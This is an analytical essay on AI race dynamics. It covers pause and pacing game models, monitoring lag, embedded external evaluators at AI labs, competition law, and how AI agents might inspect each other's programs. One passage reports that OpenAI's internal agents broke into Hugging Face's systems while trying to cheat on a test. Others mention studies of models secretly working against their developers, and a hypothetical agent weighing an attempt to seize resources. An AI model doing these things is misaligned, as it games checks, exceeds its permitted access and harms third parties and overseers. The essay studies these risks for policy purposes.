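In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a pause on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In their model, each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and develop with complete safety. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose an amount C, which can be greater than 1.

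Roussel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes a pause easier to sustain. They represent this uncertainty by a number, σ. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

| Race | C needed for a mutual pause to hold | C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
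| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do, so they need some way to trust each other. Doubling the uncertainty roughly halves the cost at which a mutual pause can hold, and reduces the need for trust even more.

The calculation is correct, but σ works as the inverse of decisiveness, not as the chance that superintelligence is impossible. Its values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to m values of 10 and 5, and one of the two states always wins. If there were an even chance that nobody could build superintelligence, and nothing were gained or lost in that case, the stakes of racing and pausing would fall in the same proportion and the thresholds would not change. The paper shows that a less decisive race makes a pause easier. It uses the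 same kind of formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Because someone still wins after a mutual pause, the "pause" is a delay for safety work rather than a permanent ban.

The states in this model also know exactly how far apart they are. Suppose one is ahead by 0.2, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes all. The leader will join a mutual pause whatever the harm from a catastrophe, C, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard will join only if C is at least 3.56, more than twice the threshold for equal states. So a known gap makes a mutual pause harder here, although near-parity was the dangerous case in the earlier models. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues fix the danger of racing at 15%, so two equal states can't keep undercutting each other until almost no safety is left.

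Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about who is ahead for future work but conjecture that it would also help. Their formulas support this in at least one case. If each state thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 ahead or 0.2 behind, a mutual pause can hold once C reaches about 0.72. That is less than half the threshold for states that know they are equal. It is also about a fifth of the threshold when both know who is ahead, because a laggard has a strong reason to race only if it knows it is behind.

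### What developers could share

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that publishing code and algorithms would bring competitors closer together, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. Merely revealing who is ahead does not itself narrow the gap. In the first two-team example, a laggard with a capability of 0.5 posed no threat to a leader with 1.6. If the leader's published code raised the laggard to 1.5, and both knew it, the risk would rise from zero to 90%.

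Bostrom is particularly worried that a close race would take away the option of pausing. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of a system is finished. If that work took six months and a less careful rival was three months behind, the leader would lose its lead by doing it. A leader might also have to give up a safety method that made its system much slower, even if it needed the method only until researchers found a better one.

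He thinks openness about capability has mixed effects. It would help governments and the public prepare and see when they needed to intervene, but it could also intensify the race. He is much more positive about openness on safety techniques, as long as developers can share them without revealing too much else. That may be hard if, as Drexler warns, safety research also produces competitively useful knowledge.

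Developers that are open about their goals could reduce enmity, because a rival that expects to benefit from another's success has less reason to give up safety for speed. In the race between teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.1 to 0.2. Reducing enmity therefore helps less once the teams know they are almost level. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the same reduction would cut the risk under public information from 42% to 23%.

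Bostrom also considers starting with open research and becoming secretive as advanced AI approaches. This would bring most of the early benefits of openness while avoiding the closest competition at the end. But a developer that can close its research whenever it likes has not committed to sharing it, so its openness would reassure its rivals less.

### How decisive the AI race looks in 2026

The leading developers are closely matched. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The lead also keeps changing between companies. In the autumn, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a new Anthropic model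 had overtaken Google's on a widely used index.

If decisiveness is low, however, it hardly matters that two developers are level. The frequent changes of leader suggest that a lead on a benchmark doesn't currently secure much. Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, drawing on reporting by Axios, describes leaders falling behind within months and investors betting that more than one company can succeed. As a contest for customers, the AI race therefore looks much less decisive than the race in which the better team always wins.

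The companies still behave as if speed matters. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing the race, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. This pace suggests that none of the four expects to gain by waiting, though it doesn't prove that any of them is neglecting safety.

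The race could also become more decisive. If AI systems take over most AI research, a developer a few months ahead might use its systems to extend its lead until nobody could catch up. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic's published timeline places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in early 2027. The forecast may be wrong, and early self-improvement might still leave several companies close together. But if a small lead started to grow by itself, decisiveness would rise while the leading developers were still nearly level, which is the most dangerous combination in the model Emery-Xu and colleagues use.

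Nobody has measured the decisiveness of this race, and a 2.7% lead on a benchmark can't be converted into the model's units. IBTimes Australia also notes that no company has defined what winning would mean. Developers act on what they believe about decisiveness, so a company that wrongly thinks the first to reach some milestone will win everything has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk in this way. Their example was excitement about language models, which is harder to dismiss as hype in 2026 than it was then, when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away.

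If the race is not yet very decisive, then on their reasoning developers should reveal more about their capabilities now and be more careful later. The switch would be hard to time, and a company that suddenly stopped publishing its results might convince its rivals that it had made a breakthrough. Public rankings already show how close the released AI models are, but they don't cover models that companies keep for internal use. A company considering whether to disclose one of these can't be sure whether it will reveal a comfortable lead or a near tie. The theoretical models discussed here are of little use for predicting how a rival would react over the following months, because developers in them choose a safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, firms watch and respond to each other over time.

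## AI laboratories that would slow down if they could see each other's progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, another of their papers, asks whether companies could slow down without such an agreement if they could see and respond to what their competitors were doing.

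### Racing and pacing

In the second paper's model, each of two companies chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, up to one unit of capability per period. Safety work advances at a fixed speed that neither company controls. There is no danger while the more capable AI stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. The companies care only about profits, so each would slow down only to protect its own.

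The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real companies. In this example, each unit of a company's own progress raises its profits by about 35%, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by about 18% (growth parameters of 0.3 and 0.2). Safety work advances at half the top speed, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.2 per period. While capability is ahead of safety, the hazard is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in each period.

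If both companies pace, meaning they develop AI no faster than safety work advances, each can expect profits worth 6.67 times what it currently earns in a period. If both race at top speed, their profits grow twice as fast, but disaster strikes after ten periods on average, so each can expect profits worth only 5 times what it currently earns in a period. This comparison depends on the risk of disaster.

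| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6.67 | 7.14 | Racing only |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

The thresholds are hazards of 0.05 and 0.15. Racing adds half a unit of capability per period compared with pacing. If both companies race, the growth rate of their profits rises by 0.05, which is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), so the extra growth is worth the danger when the hazard is below 0.05. If only one company races, its growth rate rises by 0.15, which is 0.5 × 0.3. When the hazard is above 0.15, racing would not be worth the danger even against a rival that never responded, and a company that was ahead would do better to wait for a while at the safety limit.

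Between the two lines, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both would prefer to pace, but if one will race regardless, the other can't remove the danger by slowing down and would only fall behind.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier, even though it also makes a race less dangerous. It lets companies that pace grow almost as fast as companies that race, so they give up less by holding back. If safety work advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the dividing lines would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.1 would be high enough to rule out racing.

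The companies also have to start slowing down in time. Suppose they are level, the hazard is 0.1, and their models are already more capable than safety work can handle. They will pause only if safety can catch up in less than about 2.3 periods. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and the models they had already built would still be dangerous in the meantime.

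If one company is ahead, pacing requires it to hold back while the other develops at top speed until they are level. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader expects its rival to keep racing even after catching up. Slowing down until the rival catches up would leave the leader only about 1.5% worse off than racing from the start, but that is enough to make it race.

### How long a company can hide its progress

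So far, each company has seen the other's progress immediately. Now suppose that a company releases each model some time after building it, and that its rival sees the model only then. This delay is the monitoring lag, L. Suppose also that only released models earn profits or create danger.

A company can now double its speed in secret. Its rival keeps pacing until the first model developed at the higher speed appears, L periods later, and then starts to race. By then the company that cheated has a lead of L/2, and because both now develop at top speed, the lead never shrinks.

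With the original numbers, including a hazard of 0.1, a secret sprint is worth

10 − 5e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, the sprint is worth 5, the same as an open race, because the rival responds at once. With a lag of two periods, it is worth about 5.9, still less than the 6.67 from pacing. With a lag of six, it is worth about 7.3, and each company would rather cheat. Sprinting and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 4.05 periods. A company that cheated at that lag would have a lead of about two units, and its profits would be 50% higher than in an even race as long as there was no disaster.

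If the hazard is 0.06, the longest lag at which pacing can hold falls to about 0.68 periods. A company has less to fear from starting a race when the race is less dangerous, so its rival has to detect the move sooner. Slow safety work has a similar effect. With the hazard back at 0.1 but safety advancing at 0.2 instead of 0.5, pacing can hold only up to a lag of about 0.70 periods.

Monitoring matters only when the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15. Below 0.05, the companies won't pace however well they can see each other. At 0.15 or more, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because a company wouldn't gain from sprinting even if nobody noticed. Within the range, good monitoring makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two companies that start level will still race if each expects the other to.

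The model's periods have no fixed length. If a period is a year, a hazard of 0.1 means about a 10% chance of disaster each year, and the companies could tolerate four years of secrecy. If it is a month, they face that chance every month and could tolerate four months. So the example doesn't show how much delay is safe for a real company, only that the answer depends heavily on how dangerous the companies think the race is.

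### When faster news makes it harder to stop

Faster news can have the opposite effect in the first of the two papers. There, companies develop at a fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will go beyond the point where further progress is no longer worth the danger.

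Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. A company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and it can't be sure that its rival would ever be willing to stop. In their main example, the danger is so great that both companies would do best to stop immediately. That would be worth 10 to each, compared with 1.18 if both raced forever.

Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The paper's formulas then give each company's options the following values.

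| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Stop together at an agreed moment | Carry on until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 periods | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When two companies are slow to learn what the other is doing, they can agree to stop at the same moment if both are willing, and both will do so, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean several more periods of danger.

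When news takes one period on average to arrive, waiting for proof that the other company has stopped becomes more attractive than stopping on trust. Both companies reason this way, so each waits for the other. Stopping first is worth 1.07, less than never stopping, so both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop.

When news takes only half a period to arrive, stopping first is slightly better than never stopping, because a willing rival will soon follow. One company can then stop, and the other can join it after seeing this. As news gets faster, it therefore first removes one way of stopping and later makes another possible. In this example, delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods are harmful.

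The harm also depends on an unusual level of trust. With these numbers, faster news can make stopping impossible only if each company thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, there is still some way for both to stop as news gets faster. If the companies have no doubts about each other's willingness to stop, faster news only helps. But if they deeply distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than either no improvement or a large one.

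### Why the two papers disagree

The companies learn different things in the two models. In the stopping model, a company learns that its rival has stopped. The rival can't start again, so the company can safely take advantage of it for a while, and faster news shortens the time the company has to accept extra danger. In the pacing model, a company learns that its rival has sped up, and it can speed up in response, so faster news reduces the gain from cheating.

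If the company that stopped first could resume when its rival failed to follow, the rival would gain less by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh say in their conclusion that threats to resume could support earlier stopping. They also expect such threats to support some races that continue past the point where companies would otherwise stop.

The pacing model seems to fit an ordinary slowdown at an AI company better, because the company keeps its staff and computers and can start again whenever it likes. The stopping model would fit better if a company had to dismantle a project that would take years to rebuild. But in the pacing model both companies respond sensibly to danger and to each other, which leaves out the distrust that causes the trouble in the stopping model. A company that expected its rival to race regardless of what the rival saw would have little reason to pace itself, even with perfect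 monitoring.

### Watching a rival's speed reveals its strength

In the pacing model, a company needs prompt information about its rival's conduct, meaning how fast the rival is developing AI. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, so if two companies know where they started and can watch each other's speed, they also know who is ahead. Unlike a fishing catch, an AI company's progress is hard to measure without also learning how strong the company is.

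Public information about relative power does little harm while both companies pace, because pacing keeps them level and each learns only that they are still tied. Learning of a near tie could lead companies in a one-off race to abandon nearly all their precautions, but it is less dangerous here because neither company can get ahead for long without provoking a response. The information is therefore safer when companies can keep watching each other and change course. If they learn of the tie from a single disclosure and then lose sight of each other, each may reasonably suspect the other of trying to get ahead.

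Companies that start out unequal have a harder problem. The company behind will want to see the leader slow down, while the leader will be reluctant to show how far ahead it is. A company that learned it was well behind might race harder to catch up. In the pacing model, it is supposed to do this, and the leader is supposed to let it. A real company might struggle to explain to investors who had paid for its lead why it was letting a rival catch up.

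A monitor might avoid some of this by reporting only whether each company was keeping to an agreed speed. Drexler's structured transparency would allow a device in a data centre that works on a similar principle. However, if everyone knows the agreed speed and the starting points, they can still work out a company's position from a report that it is on pace. The monitor could keep other secrets, such as how the company trains its models.

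### Putting outsiders inside the companies

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most serious dangers may arise much earlier, while the model's developer is using it internally.

Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research had an interest in arguing that someone should work inside AI companies, because it hoped to do so itself. But testing a final version before release couldn't have prevented an attack that happened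 earlier.

The incident also conflicts with the pacing model's assumption that hidden models are harmless until companies release them. If internal models can cause disasters too, a secret sprint is dangerous from the start. This should make cheating less attractive to a company that understands the risk, but rivals may suffer the consequences before they can respond.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent outside evaluation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions such evaluators as a possible way to shorten the monitoring lag. An evaluator who tracked research inside a company could reveal a sprint before the company released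 any resulting models.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

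OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower projects, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

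Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. She also said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

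In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. This seems right. To detect a secret sprint, an evaluator would need to notice that the company had started another training run, and an evaluator assigned to a single run is poorly placed to do that. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI made the acknowledgement in its own announcement.

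Even with generous access, investigators need time to reach conclusions. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a third researcher investigated OpenAI. They spent a total of six days on site and had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The monitoring lag includes the time an investigation takes as well as the time a company takes to grant access.

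### Who receives the findings

Under these arrangements, evaluators learn a lot about a company, the public learns what the evaluators can publish, and rivals learn roughly as much as the public. None of the announced arrangements includes a direct report to competitors. So when METR sees something at Anthropic, OpenAI's monitoring lag continues until METR publishes it or Anthropic reveals it some other way.

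Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

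The redactions are likely to cover much of what a rival would need to judge a company's progress. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Those details are also among the best evidence of how fast a company is advancing. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Secrecy that protects the companies' methods would also hide a sudden acceleration in their work, even if they didn't intend it to.

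One example is an earlier review in which METR assessed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions. How far a company has automated its own research may be the best indicator of its future strength. METR could check Anthropic's conclusions against the removed passages, but a rival had to rely on METR's judgment.

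Whether a rival would slow down because of an evaluator's report depends on the evaluator's independence. METR discloses when non-public evidence has influenced its conclusions, which helps. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, is less independent because Anthropic is paying for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business ties to a laboratory should evaluate it. If OpenAI suspected an evaluator of protecting Anthropic, a reassuring report would do little to persuade OpenAI to slow down.

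The evaluators may do more for pacing by changing how much hazard the companies believe they face, since their published work mostly concerns how dangerous the models are and how well the companies control them. In the earlier example, raising the hazard from 0.06 to 0.1 increased the longest lag at which pacing could continue from 0.68 periods to 4.05. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make companies willing to pace even though they still couldn't see each other clearly. Reassuring evidence would have the opposite effect, and neither company would pace if the evaluators convinced both that the hazard was only 0.04.

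This would work only if both companies believed the evidence and drew similar conclusions from it. Like the models of one-off races, the pacing model leaves out disagreement about what is safe. Two companies could each sincerely claim to be developing AI no faster than safety allows while one moved much faster than the other, and the slower one might see this as cheating. A shared evaluator could reduce these misunderstandings by applying the same test to both. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has very different access to each.

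Companies can also publish figures on their own progress. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time, which he calls an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so changes in it give some indication of how quickly a company is improving. For a rival deciding how fast to move, such data is closer to what it needs than a report on whether models behave deceptively. But a company that publishes its own figures decides when to update them and which models to include. The figures would be much more useful if an evaluator could confirm that the company had no better model.

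### What competition law allows

Competition law limits how far companies can go beyond this. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to develop products more slowly could easily fall under it. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay developing pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

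Competitors who agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since engineers who competed on price might do dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they want to prevent a disaster that would destroy the whole market, but they couldn't be confident that a court would agree.

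The pacing model doesn't require an agreement. Each company decides for itself to hold back while it sees its rival holding back, and to speed up if the rival does. American courts generally allow a company to respond independently to what it can see its competitors doing. But if companies privately exchange detailed information about their plans, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, or find that the exchange itself harms competition. An evaluator who quietly passed such information between companies might look like a cartel's go-between.

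Judges have some reason for suspicion, because cartels depend on much the same monitoring. Companies that agree to keep prices high need to catch anyone who secretly offers a discount, just as companies that are pacing need to catch anyone who secretly speeds up. Pacing also raises the companies' profits, from 5 to 6.67 in the example. An outsider who saw two companies slow down and earn more might struggle to tell whether they were avoiding a disaster or just competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes a related worry among critics, that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

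Publishing information about their progress is probably legally safer for laboratories than exchanging it privately, because customers, regulators and smaller competitors can use it too. Some legal risk would remain, because companies can also use public announcements to coordinate. Congress could exempt an approved monitoring system from antitrust law. Alternatively, a regulator could require every developer to report its progress, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

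A legal requirement could also cover companies that haven't volunteered. The pacing model covers a race between two companies, but the real one has several. While Anthropic and OpenAI watched each other slow down, an unmonitored developer could keep racing and overtake them. The danger would then depend on that developer's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to keep pacing.

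## AI systems that can inspect each other

An AI system is software, so another system might be able to read it before making a deal. Reading it could reveal the system's strength, its goals or its policy, meaning what it will do in each situation it might face. A diplomat can promise that her government will keep a treaty, but she can't hand over a file that determines what the government will do.

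Suppose an AI system that runs a port is negotiating with one that runs a railway. If the railway's system could inspect the port's strength, it would learn how long the port could survive a boycott. Inspecting the port's goals would show how much the port cares about speed compared with price. Inspecting its policy would show the lowest price it will accept, and whether it will keep to an agreed timetable when it could earn more by breaking it.

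Evidence of a rival's strength can correct a mistaken view of who would win a fight, and evidence of its goals can show how much it is willing to lose. Solving a commitment problem requires seeing the rival's policy, because only the policy shows whether it will keep a promise. Knowing its goals isn't enough, because a system that badly wants a deal may still have a policy of bluffing.

### Programs that read each other

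In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. This can happen even when they know everything about each other's strength and goals.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing whether to cooperate. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The players can cooperate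 this way even in a single meeting, without a court or threat of future retaliation.

The same method can enforce very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proves that programs able to read each other's policies can sustain any average payoffs the players could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. One program could always cooperate while its partner cooperated only 40% of the time. The partner would average 4.2 and the first program 1.2, which is still more than the 1 it would get by switching.

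Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because it defects against a program that differs from it by one blank space, even if the two would always behave identically. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. This lets them cooperate with programs that have different code without letting a defector exploit them.

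A program could instead simulate its counterpart and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution was a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally, and every simulation above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 with 5% probability and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

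### Secrets shared only with a program that will not exploit them

These programs play games in which all the payoffs are known from the start, so no player's strength is hidden. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with private information. In its main example, a country could prove its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences.

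In the dispute over the province, fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.05, and only B knew whether it was weak, giving A a 0.7 chance of winning, or strong, giving A a 0.3 chance. No ordinary bargaining procedure could guarantee peace under those conditions. Suppose B can prove its strength, but only by showing A where its defences are weak. A could then gain 0.1 from a surprise attack, and B would lose 0.15. Without an inspection, A would have to guess which of two places to attack and would lose 0.2 if it guessed wrong, so it would not attempt a surprise attack.

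If A offered a strong B 0.7 of the province in return for proof, B would have only 0.55 left after the surprise attack. B expects 0.65 from war, so it would refuse the inspection.

Conditional disclosure lets B read A's program before B reveals anything. B's program discloses its secrets only if A's program will give a strong B 0.7 and a weak B 0.3, and will not exploit the weak point. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and fights. A averages 0.5 under this deal, compared with 0.45 from war, and B gets 0.05 more than it expects from war whether it is weak or strong. A weak B can't claim the larger share, because A's program has the evidence of B's strength.

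DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including all the outcomes that waste nothing. Conditional disclosure therefore removes both the incentive to misrepresent strength and the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where an inspecting state can't promise to ignore what it sees. If the programs stay in control, it can also prevent a rising power from breaking an old promise.

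With inspection, a strong B gets 0.7 and a weak B gets 0.3. Both states would have accepted an equal split before B learned its strength, so inspection does not restore the veil of uncertainty.

The method also requires each side to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will act, since an owner could show one program and run another. Reading a program might also expose its secrets before it has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the secrets separately from the code that makes decisions. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer that reports only what their programs have agreed to share, and erases everything if a copy tries to send out anything else.

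The programs must also understand each other and aim for the same outcome. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton make a similar point about separately trained agents. Their own program uses Oesterheld's method so that it doesn't require identical code, but this makes it slightly exploitable. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. They describe the framework as an ideal and acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency it needs.

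### An agent that learns its own odds

An agent may also be unsure of its own strength. Suppose an AI agent could try to seize some resource. Success is worth 10 to it, failure 0, and a deal with its rival 6. If it believes its chance of success is 0.5, the attempt is worth 5, so it takes the deal. If it then learns that its chance is 0.8, the attempt is worth 8, and it will try unless the rival raises the deal to at least 8.

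Whether this would leave the rival worse off depends on how much a struggle would destroy. Suppose the two can share 12 if they cooperate, but a struggle leaves only 10, all of which goes to the winner.

| Agent's chance of success | Agent expects from a struggle | Rival expects from a struggle | Agent's share that both prefer to a struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 to 7 |
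| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 8 to 10 |

A fixed share of 6 works only in the middle row. If both parties learn that the agent's chance is 0.8, the agent breaks the deal, and if they learn that it is 0.2, the rival does. When these discoveries are equally likely, a fixed deal is certain to fail, and each party expects 5. If the agent's share can instead rise to 8 in the first case or fall to 4 in the second, the parties avoid a struggle and each still expects 6. Information therefore does much more harm when terms are fixed than when they can adjust.

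The party that turns out to be weaker gives up 2 in the adjustment. When the agent is strong, that party is the rival, which still keeps 4, twice what it could expect from a struggle. The agent might prefer a contract that could only raise its share, but the rival would then get 4 or 6, an average of 5. That is no better than having no deal, so the rival would have no reason to sign.

Adjustment removes some insurance, as Hirshleifer's early forecast did. If the agent valued resources by their square root, an even chance of 8 or 4 would be worth about as much as a guaranteed 5.83, slightly below the average of 6. The agent would lose much less from this risk than from a struggle.

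A more serious drawback is that adjustable terms reward strength. If the agent could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 by investing 1, it would gain at least 2 in the new deal. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both invest, each may use up 1 and end up with even odds again. The parties also need to know when to adjust the terms, so an agent that alone knew its odds would have to prove them, for example through conditional disclosure.

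### Binding oneself before looking

A program that others can read can make credible threats as well as credible promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, warns that this could lead AI agents to bind themselves too early. His model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver can still swerve.

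Suppose two agents are dividing 10. If both read each other's programs before deciding, they take 5 each. If one commits to demanding 7 without reading the other's program, and the other reads first, the second agent accepts 3 because a fight would leave it with only 1. If both commit, they fight and get 1 each. If each commits half the time, committing and reading give the same average result. A quarter of their meetings then end in a fight, and each agent averages 4, compared with 5 if both always read first.

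In this race, what each agent knows when it commits matters more than the timing. An agent will give in if it has learned of its rival's demand, but can otherwise still make its own. Each is therefore tempted not to look, though both would gain if they learned more about each other before committing. Unlike shared uncertainty about power, this ignorance is deliberate, and it makes conflict more likely.

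Agents could clash even if they wanted only to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One considers the Nash bargaining solution fair, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. If they are dividing 10 and one of them has no use for more than 5, the Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that agent 3.33 and the other 6.67. If each is committed to fighting for the rule that favours it, each regards the other as the bully, and together they demand 11.67.

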